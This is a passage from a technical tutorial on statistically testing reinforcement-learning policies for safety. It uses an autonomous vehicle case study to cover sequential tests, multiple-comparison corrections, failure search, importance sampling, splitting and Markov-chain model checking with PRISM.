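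In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder and colleagues extended sequential comparison to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that the robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, works like the gambler's bets. It starts with evidence of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

Here r is each policy's score and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which N-SCORE sets from earlier results. At a 5% significance level, the new policy counts as better when the evidence reaches 20.

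The table shows the total number of trials for five simulated tasks and five tasks on physical robots. If a task ended without a decision, the total includes its full number of trials.

| Test | Simulated trials | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

N-SCORE used 70% fewer simulated trials than the fixed-size test and 53% fewer than STEP. Most of this reduction seems to come from partial credit, because an older sequential method given the same partial-credit scores needed 604 simulated and 260 physical trials. However, a policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often, so a better progress score doesn't show that a requirement such as SR1 is met.

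### Several requirements at once

To claim that the vehicle meets SR1, SR2 and SR3 together, testers can test each requirement at the 5% level and make the claim only if all three tests pass. They do not need to correct for the number of tests. If the vehicle breaches a requirement, they will make the claim only if the test of that requirement passes by mistake. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other tests there are and however their results are related.

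Requiring a vehicle to pass all three tests lowers statistical power. If a good vehicle has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all three could be as low as 70%, and is about 73% if the results are independent. A larger margin therefore becomes more valuable with each added requirement.

Other claims do need a correction, for the same reason that several confidence intervals do. If testers declare the vehicle unsafe when any of the three tests shows a breach, the chances of error add up, and they could call a safe vehicle unsafe up to 15% of the time. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

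In the STEP experiments, the team used this correction to claim that one policy was better than another on all three simulated tasks. They tested each task at the 1% level, for a total of 3%. Testing each task at 3% would have been enough for that claim alone and would probably have taken fewer trials. The 1% level makes sense if the team also wanted to report a separate finding for each task.

*CORE-RL* uses a form of safe success rate instead of separate tests, counting a trial as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. This combined rate needs its own threshold, because keeping the 60% from SR1 would make the requirement stricter. If the agent reaches its goal in 60 of 100 missions but spends more than 20 steps in unsafe zones in 5 of those 60, only 55 missions count as successes.

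### Choosing among candidates

Keeping the best of several policies, as AMLAS-RL allows, also raises the chance of a wrong pass. If ten candidates again have a true success rate of 58%, none of them meets SR1, but each has about an 11% chance of at least 600 successes in 1,000 trials. The chance that at least one of them reaches 60% and appears acceptable is therefore about 67%.

A higher passing mark reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the ten candidates had true success rates of exactly 60%, each would have a 5% chance of reaching 626 successes, and there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. Testing the chosen policy on fresh trials solves this. According to the proof in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, the policy is fixed once the learning data have determined the candidate, so the new trials are independent tests of it.

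Without fresh trials, developers can use the Bonferroni correction, testing each of the ten candidates at the 0.5% level. This raises the passing mark from 626 to 641 and lowers the chance of passing a candidate with a true rate of 65% from 95% to 74%.

Testers can also fix the order of the candidates before seeing any results, for example from most to least cautious, and test each one at the full 5% level until one fails. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compared this method with the Bonferroni correction for choosing among twelve thresholds for safe training data. With 200 samples and a permitted error of 10%, testing in a fixed order certified a threshold in 65% of draws for the PointGoal1 navigation task, against 30% with the Bonferroni correction. Neither method exceeded the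 permitted error. The advantage depends on a sensible order, because the search ends if the first candidate fails.

Even with fresh trials, if the chosen policy fails and the developers submit another, the new policy gets its own chance to pass by luck. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) gives each candidate in such a series its own error level. Its program checks an upper bound on the candidate's cost as data arrive in batches. It promotes the candidate once the bound is within the limit, or refuses it if the data budget runs out first. The chance of promoting a candidate whose true cost is over the limit is at most the error level for that test. If a team sets its levels at 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, the chance of ever promoting an unsafe candidate stays below 5%.

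### The verdict on the York vehicle

The table compares the results for each requirement at a 5% level with the conclusions of Imrie and colleagues. SR2 appears twice, once as written and once as the limit on the mean that both teams checked. SR3 limits the chance of a collision to 10%.

| Requirement | Starts | Evidence | Verdict | Imrie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Random layouts | 602 of 1,000 and 304 of 500 arrived | Undecided | Met |
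| SR1 | Near the obstacle | 144 of 250 arrived | Undecided | Not met |
| SR2 as written | Random layouts | No count of missions over 20 steps | Probably not met | Met, judging by the mean |
| SR2 as written | Near the obstacle | Mean of 23.48 steps | Not met | Not met |
| SR2 for the mean | Random layouts | Means of 15.94 and 15.51 steps | Met | Met |
| SR2 for the mean | Near the obstacle | Mean of 23.48 steps | Undecided | Not met |
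| SR3 | Random layouts | Upper bounds of 9.1% and 7.4% | Met | Met |
| SR3 | Near the obstacle | Upper bound of 11.0% | Undecided | No failure reported |

SR2 as written is not met when the agent starts near the obstacle, because at least one of those missions took more than 20 steps. It is probably not met on random layouts either, because they can include such starts.

The team did not publish how much the time in unsafe zones varied between missions, which makes it harder to judge whether the mean meets the requirement. However, time in zones must lie between 0 and 250 steps, which limits the possible variation. For random layouts, if the true mean were 20, the standard error over 1,000 trials could be at most 2.14 steps. The observed mean of 15.94 is 1.9 of those standard errors below 20, which is enough to conclude at the 5% level that the requirement is met. For starts near the obstacle,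 the largest possible standard error is 4.3 steps, and the observed mean of 23.48 is less than one standard error above 20, so this calculation cannot confirm a breach. The data do show a breach if the standard deviation between those missions was below about 33 steps, which the team could check from its records.

The vehicle therefore should not be deployed on this evidence. Imrie and colleagues reached the same conclusion, based on the targeted results for SR1 and SR2. The evidence that the vehicle fails SR2 as written is solid, but the trials don't show a breach of SR1 anywhere. They also don't show that the vehicle meets SR1 on random layouts, where Imrie and colleagues considered it compliant. A reasonable number of further trials of the same policy is unlikely to settle SR1, whereas a retrained vehicle with a true success rate of 65% would have a 95% chance of passing in 1,000 new trials.

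## Searching for failures that random trials miss

Testers can use the York team's 250 targeted trials to estimate how the vehicle performs when a mission starts between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. To get a rate over all missions, they also need to know how often missions start in that range.

### Combining different kinds of start

Suppose testers sort the possible starts into kinds that don't overlap. Let wᵢ be the share of missions in use that begin with a start of kind i, and pᵢ the rate of some event, such as a collision, for that kind. The overall rate is

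$$P(\text{event})=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The table applies this to an invented operator who loads the vehicle beside the obstacle in 30% of missions, while the other 70% resemble the general verification trials. (Random layouts include some starts near the obstacle, so the two kinds overlap slightly, which the example ignores.)

| | Near the obstacle | Random layouts | 30/70 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 57.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
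| Mean steps in unsafe zones | 23.48 | 15.51 | 17.90 |
| Collisions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

For this operator, the estimated success rate is just under the 60% that SR1 requires. The estimate falls below 60% when more than a quarter of missions start near the obstacle, and the mean time in zones exceeds 20 steps when more than 56% do. The standard error of a combined rate is the square root of the sum of wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of trials of kind i. For this operator's success rate, it is about 1.8 percentage points, so the trials would not show whether the agent meets SR1 in this case either.

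The weights have to come from how often each kind of start is expected in use. If testers pooled the two sets of trials, they would get 448 successes in 750, or 59.7%, but they would be treating a third of all missions as starting beside the obstacle only because a third of the trials did.

The targeted collision rate averages over every direction of the goal and every arrangement of the zones, so it isn't a worst case either. If the obstacle stood between the vehicle and its goal in a quarter of the targeted trials, and all 19 collisions happened in those trials, the collision rate for such starts would be about 30%. The team could check this by sorting its 250 trials by the angle between the obstacle and the goal.

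The longer time in zones is harder to explain, since a start near the obstacle doesn't put the vehicle near a zone. One possible cause is that the reward penalizes a collision as much as 100 steps in a zone. The policy may have learned to get away from the obstacle by any open route, including through the zones.

### Starting the agent at the edge of failure

Testers who choose difficult starts by hand can cover only the difficulties they think of. Search methods automate the choice. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals for such methods: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that is good at finding failures can be useless for estimating their probability.

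*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) looks for likely failures of a ship's collision-avoidance system by training a reinforcement learning agent to steer other ships into the ship's path. The reward discourages abrupt turns so that the encounters stay realistic.

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for any failure of a trained agent. Their method has three steps:

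1. A program searches for a run that completes the task, trying one action after another. Whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and tries a different action. The run that finally reaches the goal is the reference run.
2. The program marks the boundary states, which are the states on the reference run where it had to abandon a branch. At a boundary state the task is still possible, but a wrong action can make failure unavoidable.
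3. For each boundary state, testers replay the recorded actions up to that point and then let the agent take over for a set number of steps. The agent fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state.

If an action can have several outcomes, the program has to repeat it. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, the program needs ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p) repetitions, which is 22 when p is 10% and c is 90%.

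Tappler and colleagues tested Super Mario Bros. agents that differed in the moves available to them. They ran each test ten times, for 40 steps each time. After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with the most moves failed about 38% of the boundary tests, while an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. Starting the agents slightly before or after a boundary state revealed failures that the tests starting at boundary states had missed.

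These failure rates are a poor guide to how often the agent fails in ordinary games, because it might seldom reach the states that the search found. They also cover only one route through the level. But each test is reasonably fair, since the reference run escaped from the same state.

The method would need some adaptation for the York vehicle, because its wheel speeds vary continuously and the program could not try every action. Testers could limit the search to a few fixed speeds and still let the policy use any speed once it takes over. Tappler and colleagues similarly used only two moves to find the reference run for all their agents.

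### Evolving faulty trials

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to turn recorded trials into ones more likely to fail. A classifier trained on past trials predicts which trials contain a fault, and the algorithm favours those with a high predicted chance of one. The algorithm joins the beginning of one trial to the end of another at a point where the agent assigns nearly the same values to its possible actions in both trials. It also occasionally changes a state slightly and runs the agent from there. A joined trial may be impossible, so STARLA reruns the final candidates and discards those that the agent does not reproduce.

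Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on two simple control problems, using the same number of trials for each method. In Cart-Pole, where the fault was driving a cart off its track, STARLA found 2,367 faulty trials in 5,441 and random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, where the fault was driving over the wrong edge of a valley, STARLA found 466 in 2,948 and random testing found 390.

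These gains of 32% and 19% came from tests on agents that failed often. A third of the random Cart-Pole trials and 13% of the Mountain Car trials were faulty, so the experiments don't show how well STARLA finds rare failures. Some of the faults may also depend on how the program replays trials. When the agent chose a different action from the recorded one, the program gave it the recorded state instead of the actual one and checked whether it then followed the recording. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the two states are similar and real sensors are noisy. It still seems safer to confirm each fault in an unaltered run before counting it as a failure.

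### Testing the decisions that matter most

Many of an agent's decisions hardly affect safety. A vehicle in an empty part of the yard can turn either way, but one that is heading for the obstacle may have only one safe action. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank states by this difference. Let e(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The importance of the state is

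$$\text{rank}(s)=\max_{a,a'}\big(e(s,a)-e(s,a')\big)$$

The program looks up the policy's action in the highest-ranked states and removes the other actions in those states from a model of the environment. It then calculates two probabilities of staying safe from each state, one assuming the best possible action wherever the policy's action hasn't yet been looked up, and one assuming the worst. The policy is safe from a state if the worst-case probability meets the requirement, and unsafe if even the best-case probability does not. The program repeats these steps until the two probabilities are nearly equal.

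In a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, the method classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, using 33 queries to the policy. Randomly chosen queries had to cover nearly every state to do the same. On a drone model with 25,517 states, the method found 775 states from which a policy designed to be safe behaved unsafely in the strongest wind, although a safe course was available.

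The method can prove safety over every state in the model, which no search based on running trials can do. But it needs a model with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five but removed the safety guarantee, because an untested state in a group could still be unsafe.

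### Rare failures of well-trained agents

The York vehicle collides in about one random trial in 19, so random trials reveal its collisions quickly. Search matters more for an agent that seldom fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early DeepMind study, shows how inefficient random testing can be for such agents. In one of its tasks, the agent had to keep a simulated human body standing. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 trials. Random testing would need about 330,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the number of training episodes.

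The final agent produced too few failures to train a failure predictor, so the predictor was trained on data from earlier stages of training, when the agent fell more often. It estimates the chance that the agent will fail from a given start at a given stage. To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of ordinary starts and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with new batches until the agent fails.

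| Median over five agents | Standing body | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to a failure, random starts | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Trials to a failure, predicted starts | 33 | 5 |
| Reduction in trials | 3,100 times | 198 times |
| Time to a failure, random starts | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Time to a failure, predicted starts | 6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 70 minutes for the standing body and 5 minutes for driving. Including that time, the search was still 61 and 27 times faster, respectively.

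The method depends on earlier versions of an agent failing in ways related to how the final one fails. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong starts. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starts that had led to a fall during training. This usually beat random testing, but for one of the five standing agents, none of those starts produced another fall.

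Search programs often start from failures recorded in training, and *DreamTest* (2026) identifies two ways this can inflate their results. Some recorded failures no longer happen with the final agent, and a search may score well by replaying failures the testers already had. Its evaluation therefore reruns every candidate with the final agent and counts only new failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) criticises searches guided by low reward, because a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere, which gives the search little guidance. Its method, Prior Random Testing, cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. Uesato and colleagues report far larger reductions, but the agents and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

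### Importance sampling

A search finds failures by oversampling dangerous starts, so its raw failure rate is too high. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of start x in use and q(x) the probability with which the testers draw it. Each failure counts in proportion to how much the testers oversampled its start:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{trial } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

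If the testers draw a start ten times as often as it occurs in use, they count a failure from it as a tenth of a failure. On average the estimate equals the true failure rate, because multiplying each term by q(x), the chance of drawing start x, cancels the q(x) in the denominator of its weight. This works only if q(x) is above zero for every start that occurs in use and can lead to failure.

Suppose a retrained York vehicle collides in 1 of every 10,000 missions. All the collisions happen in the 1% of layouts that have the obstacle close to the start, and the vehicle collides in 1% of missions with those layouts. The testers use such layouts in half of their trials, so they weight each collision by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

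| | Plain trials | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions expected in 5,000 trials | 0.5 | 25 |
| Variance of one trial's contribution | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Trials for a standard error of 20% of the true rate | 250,000 | 5,000 |

Importance sampling needs a fiftieth as many trials here because the testers guessed correctly where the collisions were. Suppose instead that half of the collisions come from the layouts they chose and half from the 0.1% of layouts in which the obstacle stands right in front of the goal, where the vehicle collides 5% of the time. The testers consider these layouts safe, so they draw one only once in 100,000 trials.

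A test of 5,000 trials then has only a 1 in 400 chance of including a collision in front of the goal. In the other 399 tests out of 400, the estimate is typically about 0.5 collisions per 10,000 missions, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, while the true rate is 1. In the one test that includes such a collision, the collision has a weight of 100 and raises the estimated rate to about 2%, which is 200 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but almost every test understates the risk, and the error can't be detected from that test's results.

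A common precaution is to draw some starts from p. If half come from p, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure can't distort the estimate so badly. But the 5,000 trials would still have an 88% chance of missing the collisions in front of the goal. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the limit on the weights to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with high confidence. The bound allows for failures the test may have missed, but it can be loose. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent quantities with a limited range. With weights of up to 2, it adds 3.5 percentage points to the estimate after 5,000 trials at 95% confidence, which is useless for a rate near 0.01%.

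Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to choose q. If f(x) is the chance of failure from start x, the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, they needed 15,000 trials for the standing body, compared with 510,000 using random starts. For driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. These reductions, by factors of 34 and 14, are much smaller than the reductions for finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

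They argue that the accurate estimates show their method covered the different failures. This is convincing for these two tasks, where they had measured the true rates with 20 million and 5 million random trials, but a tester who needs importance sampling usually can't make that check. As one safeguard, they suggest also running random trials and using the plain estimate if those produce several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

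In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 trials, so finding 100 failures would take about 280,000 random trials. The paper also uses importance sampling for disturbances at every step and multiplies the step weights to get the weight of a trial. This product can become very large or very small. Over 250 steps, a weight of 1.02 per step gives a trial weight of 141, and a weight of 0.98 gives 0.006.

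Much of the recent work concerns language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion that arise from a model's own random choices. It does this by altering the model to produce them more often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also amplifies failures, but it uses importance sampling only as a cross-check on an extrapolated rate, because importance sampling can miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces.

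### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. For the York vehicle, the stages could be coming within 0.4 metres of the obstacle, then within 0.3, then within 0.2, and then touching it at 0.1. Whenever a trial reaches one of these distances, the program saves the simulator's state and starts many new trials from the saved states. The failure rate is the product of the shares of trials that reach the next distance at each stage. If each share is 10%, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 trials per stage, the standard error would be about 19% of the true rate if the trials were independent. Plain random trials would need about 280,000 runs to reach the same precision.

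*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes this procedure for computer simulations in general. The procedure relies on chance after the restart, but the York policy takes no random actions. Unless the simulator adds randomness, testers would have to vary the layouts slightly at each stage while preserving their correct frequencies. The saved states must also be ones the agent actually reached. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that states prepared by the testers may differ from those that occur in use, in which case the product no longer gives the right rate.

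### Reporting the results of a search

A search that finds no failures shows only that this method did not find one within this budget. Its trials are not a random sample of missions, so testers can't use them to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, as they can with collision-free random trials. Pranger and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier search methods. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, adds that no testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation, and recommends also monitoring the agent in use.

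An unsuccessful search is more informative if the testers know how good the method is at finding failures. They can try it first on policies with known faults, such as earlier versions of the agent. If it finds those faults within 50 trials and then finds nothing in 5,000 trials of the final policy, faults of the same kind are probably rare or absent, though other kinds could remain.

How a failure found by search affects the verdict depends on the requirement. A single mission with more than 20 steps in unsafe zones breaches SR2 as written, if the mission's start can occur in use. SR3 permits collisions in up to 10% of missions, so a single collision doesn't show a breach until testers know how often starts that lead to collisions occur in use.

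They can estimate this without running the vehicle. Suppose a search finds several collisions in one kind of layout, and 50 of 10,000 randomly drawn layouts are of that kind. The layouts the search chose are likely to be unusually bad, so the testers run the vehicle on new layouts of the same kind, and it collides in 80% of them. Collisions in this kind of layout would then occur in about 0.4% of all missions. The overall collision rate must be at least that high, so it could still meet SR3 but would breach a limit of 0.1%.

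Failures found by a search belong in a separate list, with the starting state of each failure, the search method and the number of trials the search used. Adding them to the random sample would make the estimated failure rate too high, and removing similar layouts from the sample because the search has already covered them would make it too low. Developers can retrain the agent on the listed failures and check that later versions don't repeat them. The success and collision rates of the retrained policy still have to come from new random trials.

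## Checking a model built from the trials

The York verification team's model check, based on records of 5,000 trials, gave 60.4% arrivals, 5.8% collisions and a mean of 17.52 steps in unsafe zones. If two simple conditions hold, these figures are just the averages of the 5,000 trials, so the check does not independently confirm the test results.

The model is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the vehicle got there. The full situation in the yard includes the positions of eleven things and the vehicle's heading, which is far too much to tabulate. Imrie and colleagues reduced it to four items:

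- the mission status m, which is 0 outside the zones, 1 inside a zone, 2 after a collision and 3 on arrival
- the energy left
- the distance to the obstacle
- the distance to an unsafe zone, presumably the nearest

To get a finite number of states, the team must also have sorted the distances into ranges, but it does not report their widths. If the records contain nᵢ visits to state i, and the vehicle moved from there to state j on nᵢⱼ of them, the estimated probability of that move is

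$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

The team gave the chain to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates whether a formula holds for a model or how probable an event is. The formulas use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Like signal temporal logic, PCTL has operators such as F, for "eventually", but it also has an operator P for probability.

### A chain worked by hand

Suppose an invented vehicle can be on open ground, in a zone, at the goal or in a crash, and that ten trials from open ground give these paths:

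| Path | Trials |
|---|---|
| Open, goal | 5 |
| Open, zone, open, goal | 3 |
| Open, zone, zone, zone, zone, crash | 1 |
| Open, crash | 1 |

Counting every move gives:

| From | To open | To zone | To goal | To crash | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| Zone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Let g be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from open ground, and h the probability from a zone. Each equals the average of the probabilities after the next move:

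$$g=\tfrac{8}{13}+\tfrac{4}{13}h,\qquad h=\tfrac{3}{7}g+\tfrac{3}{7}h$$

The equation for h gives h = 0.75g, and substituting this into the equation for g gives g = 0.8. The expected number of steps in zones follows in the same way. Let a be the number expected from open ground and b the number expected from a zone, counting the current step:

$$a=\tfrac{4}{13}b,\qquad b=1+\tfrac{3}{7}a+\tfrac{3}{7}b$$

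The solution is a = 0.7. In the ten trials, the vehicle reached the goal eight times and spent seven steps in zones, so the chain matches the observed averages exactly.

### Why the chain returns the observed averages

This is not a coincidence. Suppose N trials all run to their end, and kⱼ of them start in state j. Every visit to j is either the start of a trial or an arrival from another step, so

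$$n_j = k_j+\sum_i n_{ij} = k_j+\sum_i n_i\,\hat p_{ij}$$

Here i runs over the states from which a mission can continue. In the example, the 13 visits to open ground are ten starts and three arrivals from a zone. Dividing by N gives

$$\frac{n_j}{N}=\frac{k_j}{N}+\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\hat p_{ij}$$

Now let Vⱼ be the number of visits to j that the chain predicts for one mission. If the chain starts in each state as often as the trials did, then

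$$V_j=\frac{k_j}{N}+\sum_i V_i\,\hat p_{ij}$$

The two sets of equations are the same. They have only one solution, because every state in the records leads to the end of a trial along some recorded path. Vⱼ therefore equals nⱼ/N, the observed average number of visits. A mission can reach the goal only once, so the predicted number of visits to the goal is the probability of success, and it equals the observed share of successes. The same holds for collisions. Adding up the visits to all states inside a zone gives the observed mean time in zones.

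The argument holds even if the real vehicle doesn't behave like a Markov chain. The York team would have got the same three figures if it had kept only the mission status, with an extra state for an empty battery.

The conditions are that the trials are complete and that the chain begins with the observed mix of starting states. By default, PRISM reports one result for a single initial state and a range for several. To get one result for the mix, Imrie and colleagues would have needed to add an artificial first state that leads to each real starting state in the observed proportion. They don't describe this step, but if they took it, their model check is equivalent to a third set of ordinary trials with about 3,020 successes and 290 collisions.

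The 5,000-trial sample is still useful because it is the largest of the York samples. Showing at the 5% level that the vehicle meets SR1 would take at least 3,058 successes in 5,000 trials, so SR1 remains undecided. The upper bound on the collision rate falls to about 6.4%, well within SR3. If the true mean time in unsafe zones were 20 steps, the standard error could be at most 0.96 steps, which puts the sample mean of 17.52 at least about 2.6 standard errors below 20.

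The chain matches the observed data only in how missions end and in average numbers of visits. In the ten invented trials, 40% of missions entered a zone, but the chain predicts 31%. It predicts that 5.4% of missions spend more than three steps in zones, compared with 10% in the trials. The chain doesn't record whether the vehicle has already been in a zone, so it allows a mission to return to one, which never happened in the trials.

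SR2 limits the time each mission can spend in unsafe zones, so a chain that doesn't track past exposure could give the wrong share of missions with more than 20 steps there. The team could add a count of zone steps to the state, but the model would then give the same share that the team could count directly from the records.

### The exchanged status codes

With the codes in the team's definition, the York requirements in PRISM's notation would be roughly:

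- SR1: P>=0.6 [ F m=3 ]
- SR3: P<=0.1 [ F m=2 ]
- mean time in zones: R{"unsafe"}=? [ C<=250 ]

The R operator calculates the expected total of a quantity, here "unsafe", which is 1 for each step inside an unsafe zone and 0 otherwise. C<=250 means the total covers 250 steps.

The printed formulas swap the codes for collision (m = 2) and arrival (m = 3). As written, they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision and at most 10% to end in arrival. The York vehicle would fail both requirements. The published results give 60.4% for arrivals, so the error is probably in the printed formulas and not in the calculation.

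Another problem with the printed formula for time in zones is that it adds up the time until m = 2. PRISM's manual page *Reward-based properties* states that such a total is infinite if the probability of reaching the target is below 1. PRISM's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a run that never reaches its target will often go on accumulating the quantity for ever. Neither arrival nor collision is certain for the vehicle, so the formula could not have returned 17.52 under either meaning of the code. Leaving out the limit of 250 steps could also give infinity, because a vehicle whose battery runs out in a zone stays there for ever in the chain.

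A few trials with known outcomes can reveal errors like these, which are easy to make and hard to see in a formula. Testers can build a chain from one trial in which the vehicle arrived after 12 steps in zones. The probability of arrival should then be 1, the probability of a collision 0 and the expected time in zones 12. If the codes are swapped, the two probabilities will be swapped too. Testers can repeat the check with a trial that ended in a collision and one that ended with an empty battery.

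The same test would reveal a problem in the printed definition of arrival, which requires the distance to the goal to be exactly zero. A moving vehicle would almost never meet that condition, so even a successful trial would give a probability of 0.

Testers should then compare the results from the full chain with direct counts. Because the two must agree, any difference points to a mistake in the formulas, the codes or the counting. Mistakes are easier to notice when the result is a number instead of true or false. "False" could mean that the vehicle is unsafe, but an arrival rate of 5.8% would make anyone who had seen the trials suspicious.

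### What the chain can add

A chain can provide information that the overall averages can't. PRISM has filters that return results for states other than the initial ones. In the invented example, a vehicle that starts in a zone reaches the goal with probability h = 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, although no trial started there.

The York team could use the chain to calculate the success rate with a full battery and the obstacle 0.2 to 0.3 metres away, then compare it with the 57.6% from the targeted trials. The comparison would be a real test of the chain because those trials didn't contribute to it.

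The chain can also show how failures happen. It gives a collision probability for every state, so testers can look for moves where that probability rises sharply and run new trials from there. Imrie and colleagues suggest that model checking could reveal, for example, that an agent tends to stay close to objects on a particular route.

These answers depend on the Markov property, which requires the reduced state to include everything that affects what happens next. The York state leaves out the distance to the goal. A vehicle about to arrive and one on the far side of the yard can therefore have the same status, energy and distances to the obstacle and zones, and the chain then assigns them the same probabilities for what happens next. The chain can also join the first half of one mission to the second half of another, producing a route that no vehicle could drive.

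Adding more detail to the state makes this less likely but leaves fewer visits to each state. If the team used ten ranges for each distance, the vehicle could be in up to 250 × 10 × 10 = 25,000 states while travelling. The 5,000 trials contain roughly 700,000 steps, an average of about 28 visits per state, and many states would have far fewer. If the vehicle made a certain move on 3 of 30 visits, the 95% interval for that move's probability runs from 2% to 27%.

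A transition that never occurred in the trials has an estimated probability of zero. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* describes methods that put an interval around each transition probability and use those intervals to calculate bounds on the final result. It also warns that a finite sample can't rule out a very rare transition unless testers already know which transitions are possible or how small their probabilities can be.

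*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compared learned chains with direct sampling on systems whose true probabilities could be calculated. The learning algorithms also chose which situations to merge into one state. When both methods had the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, direct sampling was significantly more accurate. Learned chains did well for systems with few states, such as random models with eight, but were sometimes far off for larger ones. Part of the reason is presumably that direct sampling can produce more runs in the time that learning takes.

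In one leader-election system, the true probability of success within a given number of rounds rises in jumps as the number of rounds grows, but the learned chain showed a smooth rise. In another system, failures were so rare that none appeared in the samples, and the learned chain assigned them zero probability. Direct sampling also had difficulty with these rare failures.

Wang and colleagues consider learned models more useful when testers can't restart a system many times. They learned chains for three sensors in a water purification plant from one long recording. On 7,000 readings from another day, the chains gave the next reading an average probability of over 0.97, but the readings change slowly, so they are fairly easy to predict. The team can restart the York vehicle in simulation as often as it likes, so direct trials are the better way to estimate the vehicle's overall rates.

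### Checking a policy on a known model

Model checking can provide more than a summary of trials if the transition probabilities come from somewhere else. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start with a complete model of the environment, which gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′. They ask the trained policy how likely it is to choose each action, and combine the two:

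$$P(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$$

If the policy moves up with probability 0.3 and that action leads to state B with probability 0.2, moving up contributes 0.06 to the probability of reaching B. The program builds only the states that the policy can reach and passes the resulting chain to Storm, another model checker. The result has no sampling error, but it can still be wrong about the real system if the model is inaccurate.

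In a simplified version of the game Freeway, the policy got a chicken across a road with probability 0.7. The chain had 496 states, and the check took 11 seconds. In a game about climbing a wall, the chain had 40,960 states and the check took about 22 minutes. The probability of eventually colliding with an object was 1 when the policy sampled its actions, but 0 when it always took the most likely one. The formula sets no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad action at each step can make an eventual collision certain.

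Gross and Spieker's method requires discrete states and actions and a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. The York vehicle's positions and wheel speeds vary continuously, so the team would first have to replace them with a finite set of values.

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for models too large to build in full, which runs random trials of a formal model and lets the neural network choose the actions. The results have the same kind of sampling error as the York trials. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method works without looking inside the network but requires a formal model that a program can run. The review also describes a test of the method on Racetrack, a driving task in which the agent must reach a goal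 quickly without hitting a wall.
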